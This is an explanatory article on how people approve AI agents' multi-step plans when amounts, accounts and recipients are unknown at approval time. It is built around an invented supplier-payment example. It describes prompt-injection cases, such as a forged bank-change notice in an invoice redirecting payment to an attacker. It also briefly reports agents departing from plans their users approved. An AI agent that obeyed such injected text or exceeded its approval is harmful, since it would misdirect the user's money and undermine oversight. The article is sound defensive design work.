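# Approving multi-step agent plans whose later steps depend on earlier results

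## Why an agent's plan cannot state every argument in advance

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools, such as functions that search a mailbox, read a file, query a database or move money. It often takes many steps to complete a task. Some steps are hard to undo, so many agents stop and ask a person for permission. In one common arrangement, the agent lists its intended steps at the start, and the person approves or rejects the whole plan once.

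A plan written at the start usually lacks some details. To pay a bill, an agent needs an amount and an account number, but these may be in documents it has not yet opened when the person reads the plan. The person then approves "pay the bill" without seeing the amount or the recipient. What that approval permits depends on how the designer built the approval process.

### Tool calls and arguments

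A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, the values the tool needs. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* uses the example of get_weather, a tool that takes one argument, a location. When a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model produces a call to get_weather with "Paris" as the location. The developer's program runs the function and sends the output (25 degrees, say) back to the model, which then answers the user or makes another call.

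Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the model requests a tool call, the developer's application or Anthropic's servers execute it, and the result goes back into the conversation. The loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools. Because the model only requests calls and ordinary software executes them, a developer can make that software hold a call until a person approves or rejects it.

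Developers declare in advance which arguments a tool takes, but the values come later, and sometimes they can come only from an earlier result. In an example from OpenAI's *Managing Function Calls With Reasoning Models*, the user asks for the internal ID of the coldest city after an exchange about the temperatures of several cities. The model calls a lookup tool with the argument "London", which nobody could have filled in before the temperatures were known.

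### Acting step by step and planning first

Some agents follow the pattern that *ReAct* (2022) introduced, in which the model reasons about the task, makes one call and reads the result before choosing the next call. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) labels the three parts of each turn thought, action and observation. Such an agent cannot list its steps beforehand because, as Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, its future actions stay unspecified until the observations arrive. A person can approve its calls one at a time, or approve the goal without knowing which calls the agent will make.

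A plan-first agent lists all its tool calls before making any of them. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one, built to cut costs. A ReAct agent resends its growing history to the model at every step, and planning once avoids most of this repetition. Averaged over six public benchmarks, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes and that providers charge for) than a ReAct agent, and its accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher.

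When a step in a ReWOO plan needs an earlier result, the planner writes a placeholder, such as #E1 for the evidence from step 1. A separate component stores the real result under that name once the tool returns it. A ReWOO plan can therefore list every step while some arguments are still unknown.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the step-by-step pattern for exploratory work, where each result determines what to do next, and planning first for well-defined tasks with a known set of tools. It criticizes plans mainly for being brittle, because if an early step fails, the rest may no longer make sense. The guide also describes a hybrid, in which the agent makes a high-level plan and then works step by step within each part of it. A person who approves a hybrid plan may not even see the names of the tools the agent will use.

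Planning first helps oversight because a person can inspect the plan before the agent carries it out. *Osprey* (2025), a framework for agents that operate safety-critical machinery such as particle accelerators, shows operators the full plan and lets them approve, edit or reject steps before the agent changes anything. The plan modes of coding agents use the same idea. ToolRegistry's *Approvals*, the documentation of an agent product, describes three settings: ON_START requires a person to approve the entire plan once, ON_TOOL_CALL requires approval at every external call, and NONE requires no approval. The documentation warns that requesting approval at every call can be noisy.

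A person gives advance approval by agreeing to a plan before any of its consequential steps has run. Here, "consequential" describes actions with negative side effects on the system or its environment, as in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). Sending money or an email can be consequential, but reading an invoice normally is not, so approval can still count as advance approval if the agent has already done some reading.

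Approval gives the agent a grant, which Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, define as a delegation of part of the user's authority under stated conditions. They distinguish a grant from the availability of a tool. An agent with a payment function can technically pay anybody, but the grant determines whom it may pay. They also observe that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user delegates authority, since the agent may discover a resource or switch tools only after seeing intermediate results.

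### A payment example

In this invented example, a user in a company's accounts department asks an agent to pay the open invoices from Northwind Paper, a supplier, and email the receipts. The agent replies with a six-step plan and asks for approval.

| Step | Stated in the plan | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the open invoices | Tool; supplier's name | Nothing |
| 2. Read each invoice | Tool | Which invoices, and how many |
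| 3. Look up the supplier in the company register | Tool; supplier's name | Nothing |
| 4. Pay each invoice | Tool; supplier's name | Number of payments; amounts; bank account |
| 5. Email a receipt for each payment | Tool | Email address; the receipts themselves |
| 6. Archive each invoice | Tool | Which invoices, and how many |

The user knows the supplier, the tools and the order of the steps, but not how many invoices there are, their total, which account the money will go to or which address the receipts will go to. When the agent runs the plan, it finds three invoices, for €1,240, €980 and €2,150, a total of €4,370. The plan's six lines become fourteen tool calls: one to list the invoices, three to read them, one to look up the supplier, and three each for paying, emailing and archiving.

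Only steps 1 and 3 can run exactly as written. The other four are dependent steps, meaning an earlier step's result determines at least one of their arguments or whether they run at all. An unknown argument is one that has no value yet when the person approves the plan. The most important unknown arguments here are the amount and the account in step 4.

More careful planning would not fill in every missing argument. Some values are in a record that the agent could have opened earlier, such as the supplier's entry in the register. Others don't exist until the run is under way, such as a receipt that can be attached only after the bank has made the payment. In some cases the planner cannot tell which arguments a call will need. Chow and colleagues found this in a test web shop whose documentation says product options are optional when adding an item to the cart. In practice, the call fails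 for clothing and shoes unless it includes a size and a colour. The options differ from product to product, so the agent has to look at the product before it can construct the call.

### Two kinds of dependence

Often an earlier result only supplies a value for a later step (value dependence). For example, the agent gets Northwind's account number from the register and puts it into the payment call, but the payment step is otherwise the one the user approved.

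In control dependence, an earlier result determines whether a step runs, how often it runs, or which tool it uses. For example, the agent makes one payment for each invoice on the list, and none if the list is empty. The same result can create both kinds of dependence. The invoice list supplies the identifiers for step 2 and determines the number of payments in step 4.

A planner can allow for much control dependence in advance. Baya, the web agent that Chow and colleagues built, turns the user's request into a Python program before it accesses the live website. Data from the site can then fill the program's variables or select among its existing branches, but cannot introduce a new operation. "For each open invoice, pay it" can be planned this way because the action inside the loop is fixed, even if the number of repetitions is not yet known.

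Other tasks cannot be fully planned in advance. Chow and colleagues give the example of a request to open the inbox, find the email from the boss and do whatever it says. The steps are in the email, so nobody can list them before the agent has read it. Such a task needs replanning, in which the agent changes its remaining steps based on what it finds. Wang and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a user asks an agent to check the inbox and reply to urgent emails. The general course is clear, but the agent cannot know in advance which messages need a reply or what it must look up to write one.

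How often tasks need replanning depends heavily on which tasks one counts. An earlier analysis cited by Chow and colleagues found that no tasks in WebArena, a collection of tasks on test websites, needed it. A fixed program could complete 81% of them without consulting a language model during the run. The other 19% also had fixed steps, but a model had to interpret some text, such as product reviews. These figures describe only the steps, not their arguments. Chow and colleagues' example of the more predictable class is adding the highest-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200 to a cart, and a person approving that plan in advance still would not know which headphones the agent will pick.

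### Prompt injection

Unknown arguments are more worrying because some of what the agent reads may be dishonest. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material the agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that this works because language models operate on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. For example, one of the Northwind invoices might include a false notice that the supplier has changed banks, followed by the attacker's account number.

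A step-by-step agent reads injected text just before it chooses its next action. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) calls this the worst possible time, because the text can then steer the agent into entirely new actions. An agent that follows a fixed plan avoids this, though injected text can still corrupt the values used in the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Its plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to write an email, with the boss's address filled in and the body left blank. Malicious text in a calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email however the attacker likes.

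The payment plan is riskier because the account number is one of the blanks. If the agent takes that number from the doctored invoice, the money goes to the attacker even though the tools and the order of the steps match the approved plan exactly. Chow and colleagues call this kind of attack outcome manipulation and say that Baya does not protect against it.

Much of the evidence on how agents handle such attacks comes from two test suites. The first version of AgentDojo had 97 user tasks and 629 injection cases, each of which pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. The tasks cover office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking. The suite has since added more injection tasks from *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a variant that the US government publishes.

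*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to be harder than its predecessor. It has 60 open-ended tasks and 560 injection cases in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Every task requires the agent to replan and includes at least one genuine third-party instruction, such as a notice to log in before checkout, that the agent must follow to finish.

Even a two-step task can contain an argument that is unknown when the agent makes its plan. Li and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring planning during the run. Their example of a task that an agent can plan fully in advance is a request to pay the bill in a file named bill-december-2023.txt, where the agent reads the file and then sends the money. The agent can choose both tools in advance, but the payment details are in the file, so a person who approved the plan beforehand would approve a payment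 whose details were still blank. Similarly, another AgentDojo task asks the agent to invite Dora to Slack and says that her email address is on her website, so the agent can't include the address in its plan.

A designer can respond to these gaps in three ways. The first is re-approval, in which the agent asks the person again once a dependent step's arguments have real values. The second is for the person to approve in advance a parameter envelope, which is the set of argument values the agent may use, stated as limits, permitted sources, counts and an expiry. The third is to let the plan run and have the software stop it at a divergence, which is a difference between the run and the approved plan in a value, in the steps taken, or in a fact the plan relied on.

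## What an approval given in advance covers

Suppose the user approves the Northwind plan, whose payment step amounts to "pay the supplier's invoices". Somebody has to decide which payments that approval covers before a designer can choose how to handle the missing values.

The user's approval can be read in at least three ways. On the expected-values reading, it covers only payments that match what the user had in mind, perhaps a few invoices of ordinary size paid to the usual account. On the procedure reading, it covers any values that the described steps return, so the user has approved whatever the agent finds by listing the open invoices and looking up the supplier as planned. On the purpose reading, it covers whatever serves the user's aim, presumably to settle what the company owes Northwind.

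When nothing unusual happens, all the readings of the approval lead to the same result. Under each one, the agent may pay three invoices totalling €4,370 to Northwind's long-standing account.

### Where the readings come apart

Suppose Northwind has moved to another bank, and a colleague entered the new account in the company register last week without telling the user. The expected-values reading excludes a legitimate payment to the new account, while the other two readings allow it. Now suppose a fraudster tricked the colleague into making the same change. The procedure reading still allows the payment, because the lookup ran as planned. The purpose reading excludes it, but the agent can't tell the two situations apart by looking at the register.

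Suppose a fourth invoice, for €1,900, arrives after the user approves the plan and before the agent lists the invoices. The procedure reading covers it because it is open. The purpose reading covers it only if the company owes the money. The expected-values reading excludes it if the user was expecting three invoices. If the user never checked and had no number in mind, that reading doesn't settle whether the invoice is covered.

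Finally, suppose Northwind sends its €980 invoice again under a new number, and the invoice system lists both copies as open. Under the procedure reading, the agent may pay both, but under the purpose reading it may pay only one, because the first payment clears the debt. The expected-values reading rules out the second payment only if the expectations cover the number of payments or their total, since each payment is for an ordinary amount and goes to the usual account.

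| Case | Expected values | Procedure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine new account in the register | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Fraudulent new account in the register | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Fourth invoice, paper delivered | Unclear unless the user expected a certain number | Covered | Covered |
| Fourth invoice, paper never ordered | Unclear unless the user expected a certain number | Covered | Not covered |
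| Second copy of the €980 invoice | Unclear unless the user expected a certain number or total | Covered | Not covered |

The purpose reading looks best in this table only because the left-hand column includes facts that the agent may not have. The agent has to judge from documents what serves the purpose. If it believes an injected notice of new bank details, it will conclude that the user wants the payment sent to the attacker's account.

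The expected-values reading is the most protective where the user had definite expectations, but nobody wrote them down, so software has nothing to compare the payment with. The procedure reading is much easier to check, but it makes the user responsible for every error in the company's records. It also depends on how completely the plan describes the procedure. In the Northwind plan, the agent looks up the supplier in step 3 and pays in step 4, but the plan does not explicitly require step 4 to use the account found in step 3. An agent that copied the account number from an invoice could claim to have followed the plan.

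### A description and the thing it picks out

Some of this disagreement comes from phrases like "the account in the register". A user who approves a payment to that account might be approving whichever account is in the register when the agent pays, or the particular account that is there when the user approves it.

If the user approves the description, the agent may pay whichever account the register lists for Northwind at the time of payment, whereas approving the thing itself permits payment to the account listed when the user approved the plan. Nobody notices the difference unless someone changes that account in the register between approval and payment. "The open invoices" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean the invoices open when the user agreed or those open when the agent looks, and only the second set includes the fourth invoice.

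Approving the description lets honest corrections through without another question, but it gives anyone who can edit the register some control over the money. Approving the account itself protects against later edits but also blocks genuine corrections, and it makes sense only if someone has looked up the account before the user agrees. Zhou and Zhang mention a system called ZTAC that takes this second approach. It identifies the target object before the authorization decision and checks, at the moment of use, that the operation reaches that same object. For Northwind, this would mean looking up the account in the register before asking for approval.

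The agent can also get the correct value from the wrong source. Suppose it copies an account number from an invoice, and the number matches the one in the register. If the user approved that particular account, the payment is covered. If the user approved "the account in the register", the agent has skipped the register lookup that made that description safe to approve, and the same shortcut could later send money to a thief. An approval can rule out the shortcut with a source rule, which specifies the record a value must come from.

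The philosophy entry *The Scope of Consent* distinguishes the content of an act of consent from its normative scope, the set of actions it makes permissible. Someone who lets a guest into her home does not thereby let in anyone else, or permit the guest to kiss her. The words a person agreed to therefore don't settle which actions the agreement permits, and theorists disagree about what connects the two.

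### Whose understanding counts

In his book *The Scope of Consent*, the philosopher Tom Dougherty compares three accounts of what consent covers. One is based on the consent-giver's mental state, one on successful communication, and one on evidence. Dougherty favours the account based on evidence.

Dougherty's chapter *The Permissive Intention Principle* presents the case for intention. The argument starts from autonomy, holding that control over whether you consent has little value unless you also control what you consent to. On this principle, the scope of consent depends on the giver's "permissive intentions", which are intentions to release another person from duties owed to the giver. These intentions divide possible interactions into those the giver means to permit and the rest.

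People can intend to permit things they don't expect, so an appeal to the user's intention doesn't by itself support the expected-values reading. The user may expect to pay about €4,000 and still intend to permit whatever Northwind is properly owed. Users also lack specific intentions about cases they didn't foresee. If the user never thought about a duplicate invoice, there may be no fact about whether they intended to permit paying it, beyond what they would say if asked.

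On the evidential account, the scope of an approval depends on the evidence about how to interpret what the consent-giver did. Suppose the user privately meant only this month's invoices, but the screen showed "open invoices" and nothing in the request or in past practice suggested a narrower meaning. The approval would still cover an overdue invoice from April. This account seems better suited to software, because the agent has access to the request, the plan and the company's records but not to the user's private intentions. It also means that the wording on the approval screen helps determine the scope.

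Dougherty's account includes a duty of diligence, so the evidence that counts goes beyond what the recipient noticed. An agent can't widen its permission by failing to open the register. One objection is that a person who doesn't check whether they have consent is careless, but whether they have it seems to be a separate question. The distinction could affect what the company can complain about after a bad payment. If diligence helps to determine the scope of the permission, a payment made without the check may have been unauthorised. If diligence is a separate duty, the payment may have been authorised but made carelessly.

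Under American agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, authority also depends on the evidence available to the person acting. The standard summary of this law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal (the person the agent acts for) wants the action. That belief must accord with what the principal has expressed in words or conduct (the principal's "manifestations").

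Under Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, an agent may do what the principal's manifestations designate or imply, along with acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. Both depend on what the agent reasonably understands when deciding how to act. If the agent knows that the principal meant something specific, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the instructions mean what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take them to mean, given any circumstances the agent has notice of.

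The test applies when the agent acts, so what the agent learns after an approval can narrow what the approval covers. An agent that has read both copies of the €980 invoice has notice that they match, and a reasonable person would not pay the second without asking. The agent also has reason to stop and check if an invoice gives a new bank account while the register still holds the old one. The approval probably covers a fourth invoice if it is for an ordinary paper order, but probably not if it is for €40,000 of machinery.

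This is the purpose reading, except that the agent's view of the objective has to fit what the principal expressed. Open Casebook gives an example in which Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign a purchase agreement, because that is part of buying. But if the seller, an old enemy of Paul's, adds a clause that requires Paul to arbitrate his claims over childhood bullying, Adam has no authority to accept it.

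The boundary isn't always so clear. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case about roofers who ordered, opened and installed shingles for homeowners. The court held that the contract terms on the shingle packages bound the homeowners. In both cases the agent's purchase came with terms that the principal had never seen. One difference is that the shingle terms concerned the goods, while the clause in Paul's contract concerned something unrelated.

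Agency law is more useful to designers as a guide to what users will find fair than as a rule for software to apply. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, so it doesn't directly govern a language model. Courts also decide what was reasonable after the event, with both sides present, whereas payment software has to decide before the money is sent. A model can guess what is reasonable, but it would base that guess on the same documents that might mislead it.

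### When nobody named the amount

European payment law covers approvals that leave out a value. Article 76 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015) gives a payer the right to a refund of an authorised payment if the authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the amount exceeded what the payer could reasonably have expected. What counts as reasonable depends on the payer's previous spending pattern, the contract with the payment provider and the circumstances of the case. The payer may have to prove that these conditions hold, but the refund is for the full amount, not only the excess.

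So an approval that names no amount still counts as authorisation. The law then applies something like the expected-values reading afterwards, using an expectation that other people can check against past payments. If Northwind's invoices are usually one or two thousand euros and it collects €21,500, the payer has a good argument against the charge even if they had no figure in mind.

The rule wouldn't help much with the Northwind plan, though. It covers only payments initiated by or through the payee, such as a supplier's direct debit, and here the payer's own agent sends a bank transfer. It also concerns only the amount, but a duplicate payment of €980 is not unusually large, and a payment to a thief's account may be for the correct amount.

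The Payment Services Regulation is due to replace the directive, which the European Union still lists as in force in a consolidated version of January 2025. The regulation's agreed text, which the Council of the EU (2026) published in April, keeps the refund right for payments initiated by or through the payee, with eight weeks from the debit to claim. In *Two EU sites, two clocks*, Berryman (2026) reported on 2 November that the Council had adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October, but that Parliament's second reading was still to come. In its April guide, *Impact of PSD3* (2026), the law firm Clifford Chance says most of the rules will apply 21 months after entry into force. It estimated that they would apply in the first half of 2028, but it also expected formal adoption in spring 2026, so that date will probably slip.

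The new text doesn't obviously protect purchases by AI agents. In *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, Berryman (2026) argues that a purchase an agent makes at the customer's request is not a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT), and so cannot skip customer authentication on that ground. Berryman is writing about authentication, not refunds, but treats the agent's action as coming from the customer's side, and the refund right mostly leaves out payments initiated from that side.

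The agreed text is stricter about who receives the money. A payment initiation service, which starts payments from a customer's bank account at the customer's request, may not change the amount, the payee or any other feature of the transaction. If a bank follows the account identifier in a payment order, the payment legally counts as correctly executed with regard to the payee. So if a user approves a payment to "Northwind Paper" and the name is matched to the wrong account number, the error happens before the bank's part begins, although the regulation also has rules for discrepancies between a payee's name and the identifier.

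During the negotiations, Parliament proposed a standard closer to a strict expected-values reading. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2024), in *PSR*, quotes a draft recital under which permission would require the payer's intention, based on full knowledge of facts including the amount, the recipient and the purpose. The association warned against such a subjective approach to authorisation. Taken literally, the draft standard would invalidate the Northwind approval, because the user didn't know the amounts. The agreed article on authorisation requires the payer's consent but doesn't list facts the payer must know.

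### Choosing within a grant and widening it

After a person approves a plan, the agent keeps finding new information, and some of it should affect what the agent does. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between using information to resolve a choice the approval already allows, which takes suitable evidence, and treating it as a reason to widen the approval, which takes a decision by someone with the authority to make it. In their example, a user allows an agent to send a report to a partner's contact. A trusted directory identifies that contact as Alice, which resolves a choice the user has already permitted. A retrieved document then contains an instruction to copy Bob as well. Bob would be an additional recipient, so the document can't authorise copying him, however relevant it is to the task.

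The Northwind register serves the same purpose as the directory. The user has already given permission to pay Northwind, and the company keeps the register to record suppliers' accounts. An entry that names Northwind as payee supplies only the detail of where to send the money.

Suppose one invoice includes a line asking the company to send €150 of the total to a courier, Halden Freight. This would add a second payee, so the agent needs a new approval, even if the request is honest. Suppliers do sometimes ask customers to pay a third party, and the user might well agree. But Northwind cannot expand a permission that the user gave the agent, even if Northwind is proven to have written the line.

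A source can have authority over one detail and none over another. The same invoice is good evidence of how much Northwind is charging, poor evidence that Northwind has a new bank account, and no basis for paying someone else. A designer who marks sources only as trusted or untrusted loses this distinction, and restricting the form of an answer doesn't restore it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a source that may only answer yes or no when asked whether a draft is approved for release. Even a one-word answer could cause confidential data to leave the organisation. Likewise, if an agent asks a document-reading model whether the supplier has changed banks and accepts only yes or no, the invoice still influences where the money goes.

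People can hand over some of this power in advance. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a workflow that permits instructions from a manager's task list, within a bounded set of actions. A company could similarly give its purchasing department the authority to change suppliers' accounts in the register, and decide that agents should follow those changes.

The distinction works well for Alice and Bob, and for Halden Freight. It is less decisive for a changed account, because the answer depends on what the user approved. If the user approved paying "the account in the register", using a new entry resolves a choice. If the user approved the particular account listed at the time, paying another one widens the grant. Zhou and Zhang's rule needs a grant with stated boundaries, and "pay the supplier's invoices" doesn't have them, so someone still has to decide how to read the approval.

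Another problem with the duplicate invoice is that the grant may already be used up. Zhou and Zhang discuss an agent that has permission to buy one item and whose purchase request times out. The purchase may have gone through, so a retry could buy a second item. They suggest giving the operation an identifier that stays the same across attempts, so that the service can recognise a repeat. A check on invoice numbers would miss Northwind's duplicate, because the second copy has a new number. The approval therefore has to limit payments by something both copies share, such as the delivery they bill for.

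### Wording on which the readings agree

A designer can avoid much of the argument by writing an approval for which the readings give the same answer. For the Northwind payments, it might be worded like this:

> Pay the Northwind Paper invoices that were open at 9:00 today, once for each delivery. Pay the amount on the invoice, up to €2,500 each and €5,000 in total. Use the account that the register held for Northwind at 9:00, which ends in 4471. Ask me before making any other payment.

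This wording specifies which invoices count and at what moment, where the amount and the account come from, how large the payments may be, and what uses up the permission. Showing the last digits of the account also lets the user notice a change a colleague made last week. The final sentence is the agent's instruction for cases nobody foresaw.

The agent asks the user about any change to the register at 10:00, genuine or not, about a fourth invoice that arrives after 9:00, and about a second bill for the same delivery. The screen now shows what the user expects, and the procedure can return only values that fit. Reading the approval by its purpose gives the same result, because under section 2.02 an agent's view of the objective has to accord with what the principal expressed, and here the principal has asked to hear about anything else. These limits fail if the agent can ignore the text.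 Developers have reported agents that departed from plans their users had accepted, so the payment software must check the terms too.

A payment can still fit every term of the approval and defeat its purpose. This happens if a fraudster's account was already in the register at 9:00 and the user doesn't recognise the digits as wrong, or if the invoice is for €1,900 of paper that never arrived. To exclude that invoice, the approval would have to turn part of the purpose into a condition that software can check, such as allowing payment only for deliveries that the warehouse has recorded.

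## Finding the unknown arguments and resolving them before asking

An approval can state an account and a spending limit only if someone has worked out which arguments the plan leaves blank. A designer can find these by making the planner write a named placeholder for every missing value. The agent can then fill in many of them before it asks for approval, because it can get the values just by reading.

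### Placeholders for missing values

Planners used placeholders long before language models. *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information* (Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues, 1992) specified UWL, a planning language that includes them. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) describes Rodney, a software agent that used UWL to plan tasks on UNIX computers. In UWL, a name that begins with an exclamation mark is a run-time variable, which stands for information that becomes available only when the plan runs. For example, the UNIX command wc counts the characters in a file, and UWL represents the count as `!char`. The planner doesn't have this number when it makes the plan, but it can identify the command that will supply it.

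ReWOO's evidence variables, such as #E1, do the same job for a language model. Xu and colleagues got better results when they told the model that writes the final answer to use the evidence "with caution". But later tool calls use the evidence before that model receives it, and their experiments included tools for sending email and trading stocks.

Current frameworks have similar notation. In Paragon Intelligence's *Tool Planning Guide*, which documents a framework for building agents, `$ref:weather_tokyo.temp` means the temperature field in the result of the step called weather_tokyo. The software scans the arguments for these references to find which steps depend on others. It then runs the steps in waves, filling in the references for each wave from the results of earlier waves. If a step fails, the software skips the steps that depend on it and continues with the rest.

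If a reference points to a field that doesn't exist, Paragon's software inserts null, an empty value. That could be dangerous in a payment plan, because a payment tool that receives no account number might use a saved one. Treating an unresolved reference as a failed step is safer.

### Labelling the Northwind plan

In the table below, `#3.account` means the account field in the result of step 3. Each argument has one of four labels:

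- **Fixed:** the value is in the plan.
- **Copied:** the software takes the value unchanged from an earlier result.
- **Derived:** the model works out the value from an earlier result.
- **Open:** the plan gives neither a value nor a source.

| Step | When it runs | Argument | Written in the plan as | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List open invoices | Once | Supplier | "Northwind Paper" | Fixed |
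| 2. Read invoice | For each invoice in #1 | Invoice ID | `#1.id` | Copied |
| 3. Look up supplier | Once | Supplier | "Northwind Paper" | Fixed |
| Replanning point | If step 2 or 3 finds no usable record | Any | Extra reading steps only | Open |
| 4. Pay invoice | For each invoice in #2 | Payee | "Northwind Paper" | Fixed |
| | | Account | `#3.account` | Copied |
| | | Amount | Amount due, from the text of #2 | Derived |
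| 5. Email receipt | For each successful payment in #4 | Address | ? | Open |
| | | Attachment | `#4.receipt` | Copied |
| | | Message | Short note based on #4 | Derived |
| 6. Archive invoice | For each successful payment in #4 | Invoice ID | `#4.invoice_id` | Copied |

The second column marks the loops of unknown length, the conditional steps, and the one place where the agent may replan. There, the agent may add reading steps if a record is missing, but it may not add a payment. Some replanning is hard to avoid. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses ReWOO alongside a later system, Plan-and-Act, whose developers found replanning important for reliable web navigation.

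The references also give the dependency graph:

```
1. List invoices --> 2. Read invoices --+

+--> 4. Pay --+--> 5. Email receipts
3. Look up supplier --------------------+             |

+--> 6. Archive invoices
```

A graph built only from references can miss a dependency. Suppose step 6 took its invoice ID from the list in step 1. The ID would be correct, but nothing in the arguments would connect archiving to payment. Software that runs each step as soon as its references are ready would then archive the invoices before paying them. Taking the ID from the payment result instead adds the missing dependency. A designer should therefore check whether each step should still run if an earlier one fails.

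The labels also show where the model can influence a value. Software can check the source of a copied value at run time by comparing the value with the stored result. It can't do that with an amount the model reads from a scanned page, and text injected into the page might affect the model's reading. If the invoice system stores the amount due in its own field, the designer can change this argument from derived to copied. A copied value can still be wrong if the record is wrong.

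### Terraform's unknown values

Software engineers already approve plans in which some values are still unknown. Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up servers and other infrastructure from a written configuration, shows the user a plan and asks for approval before applying the changes. Some values don't exist at the planning stage, such as the ID a cloud service assigns when it creates a server. The plan shows these as "(known after apply)", as HashiCorp's *References to Named Values* explains.

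Any value calculated from an unknown value is also unknown. If Terraform has to look something up using an unknown value, it postpones the lookup until after approval and shows the results as unknown in the plan. But Terraform doesn't allow the number of copies of a resource to be unknown, because it needs that number to make the plan. Under the same rule, an agent couldn't plan one payment per invoice before listing the invoices.

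After the user approves, Terraform plans each change again with the values now known and compares the two plans. According to HashiCorp, a value that was known in the initial plan must be identical in the final one, while an unknown value may become any value of the right type. If a known value has changed, Terraform stops with the error "Provider produced inconsistent final plan". (A provider is the plug-in that connects Terraform to a particular service.) One user reported this error in the forum thread *Getting provider produced an inconsistent plan error for hashicorp/random* after a package's identifying string changed between the two plans.

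The planned action can change too. Another thread, *Does a framework resource plan modifier run multiple times like a validator?*, gives an example in which the second version replaces the resource (deletes and recreates it) instead of updating it. Terraform raises the same error. If the user runs Terraform again, the new plan shows the replacement, and the user can decide whether to accept it.

These checks protect the values the user saw but do almost nothing to protect values left blank. If the Northwind plan marked the account number "known after apply", any string would pass the comparison, including a thief's account number.

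### Reading before asking

Etzioni and colleagues list three options for a planner that lacks information. It can plan for every contingency, make assumptions and replan if they prove false, or gather information while planning. They chose the last for Rodney because it's hard to plan for unknown contingencies, and it isn't sensible to assume some things, such as a file's location.

Gathering information first also works when a step must be repeated an unknown number of times. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a planner called XII that, when asked to print every file in a directory, lists the files and then plans a print step for each one. This works because the listing command returns every file. An invoice tool that returned only the first fifty results might leave some out. XII also has to account for any later step that might add a file to the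 directory, since its list would then be incomplete, as the agent's list would be if a fourth Northwind invoice arrived.

The agent must not change the facts it is trying to find. Etzioni and colleagues describe an agent asked to find the file named core-dump. It could satisfy the request by renaming somebody's paper core-dump, which would destroy the paper if the next step deletes that file. UWL therefore has a separate goal type, find-out, for learning whether something is true without making it true. A payment agent could make a similar mistake by copying an account number from an invoice into the register and then "finding" it there. The simplest protection is to give the agent no write access while it explores.

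Zhou and Zhang propose authorising exploration separately. The user first allows limited reading. The agent uses what it learns to look for a plan that fits the permission it already has, and makes a separate request for anything more. They point out that choosing a plan may require less access than carrying it out. The Northwind user could allow the agent to read the supplier's open invoices and register entry without letting it pay.

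The plan modes of coding agents work similarly. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes how an agent adding a new interface component first reads related files and runs commands to trace how data moves through the program. It then proposes which files to change and how. Cursor's *Plan Mode* also has the agent ask clarifying questions before it writes the plan, which is a good way to settle unknown arguments.

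The products enforce the restriction in different ways. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, plan mode in its coding agent, Claude Code, normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. The agent may run shell commands while exploring. By default, a second model reviews these commands if the product's automatic mode is available; otherwise, the user must approve any command that is not on a read-only list. If the user has made it possible to bypass permissions in a session, neither check applies and edits are not blocked. In the example in Docker's *Session Plan Tool*, one agent with read-only access to files writes the plan and another carries it out.

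"Read-only" planning modes don't always restrict outside tools. Continue's *What is Plan mode?* describes a mode that bars file edits and terminal commands but allows every tool connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to other software. By that description, a payment tool connected through MCP would still be available during planning. The planning agent in Kiro, a coding product from Amazon Web Services, cannot use MCP tools at all.

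Approving a plan can also permit more than the steps it lists. In Claude Code, approval ends plan mode and switches the session to another permission mode. The user chooses whether the agent then works without routine permission prompts or asks about each edit. That mode determines which actions the agent may take without asking, whether or not they were in the plan.

### The limits of reading first

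Reading a record can disclose it to others. Zhou and Zhang treat permission to read a record as separate from permission to send it to an outside service. If the agent uses an online service to extract text from the Northwind invoices, that service receives the company's prices and bank details. Reading can also cost money, as when the agent buys a credit report on a supplier. Golden and colleagues found that unnecessary reading was expensive, and designed XII to skip a lookup when it already had complete information.

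Reading the invoices before writing the plan increases the risk of prompt injection, because a false notice in one of them can influence the steps as well as the values. Coding agents take this risk in plan mode, where they explore first and write the plan afterwards. A payment agent can avoid most of it by writing the plan with placeholders, running only the reading steps, and letting software fill in the copied values. The replanning point brings back some of the risk, which is why the Northwind plan allows only extra reading there. Even then, injected text could make the agent open a web address that contains confidential data, so the designer should also restrict where the agent may read.

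Values can go out of date while the user is deciding. The agent that Golden and colleagues used attached expiry times to what it had learned, and a payment agent could do the same with the register entry.

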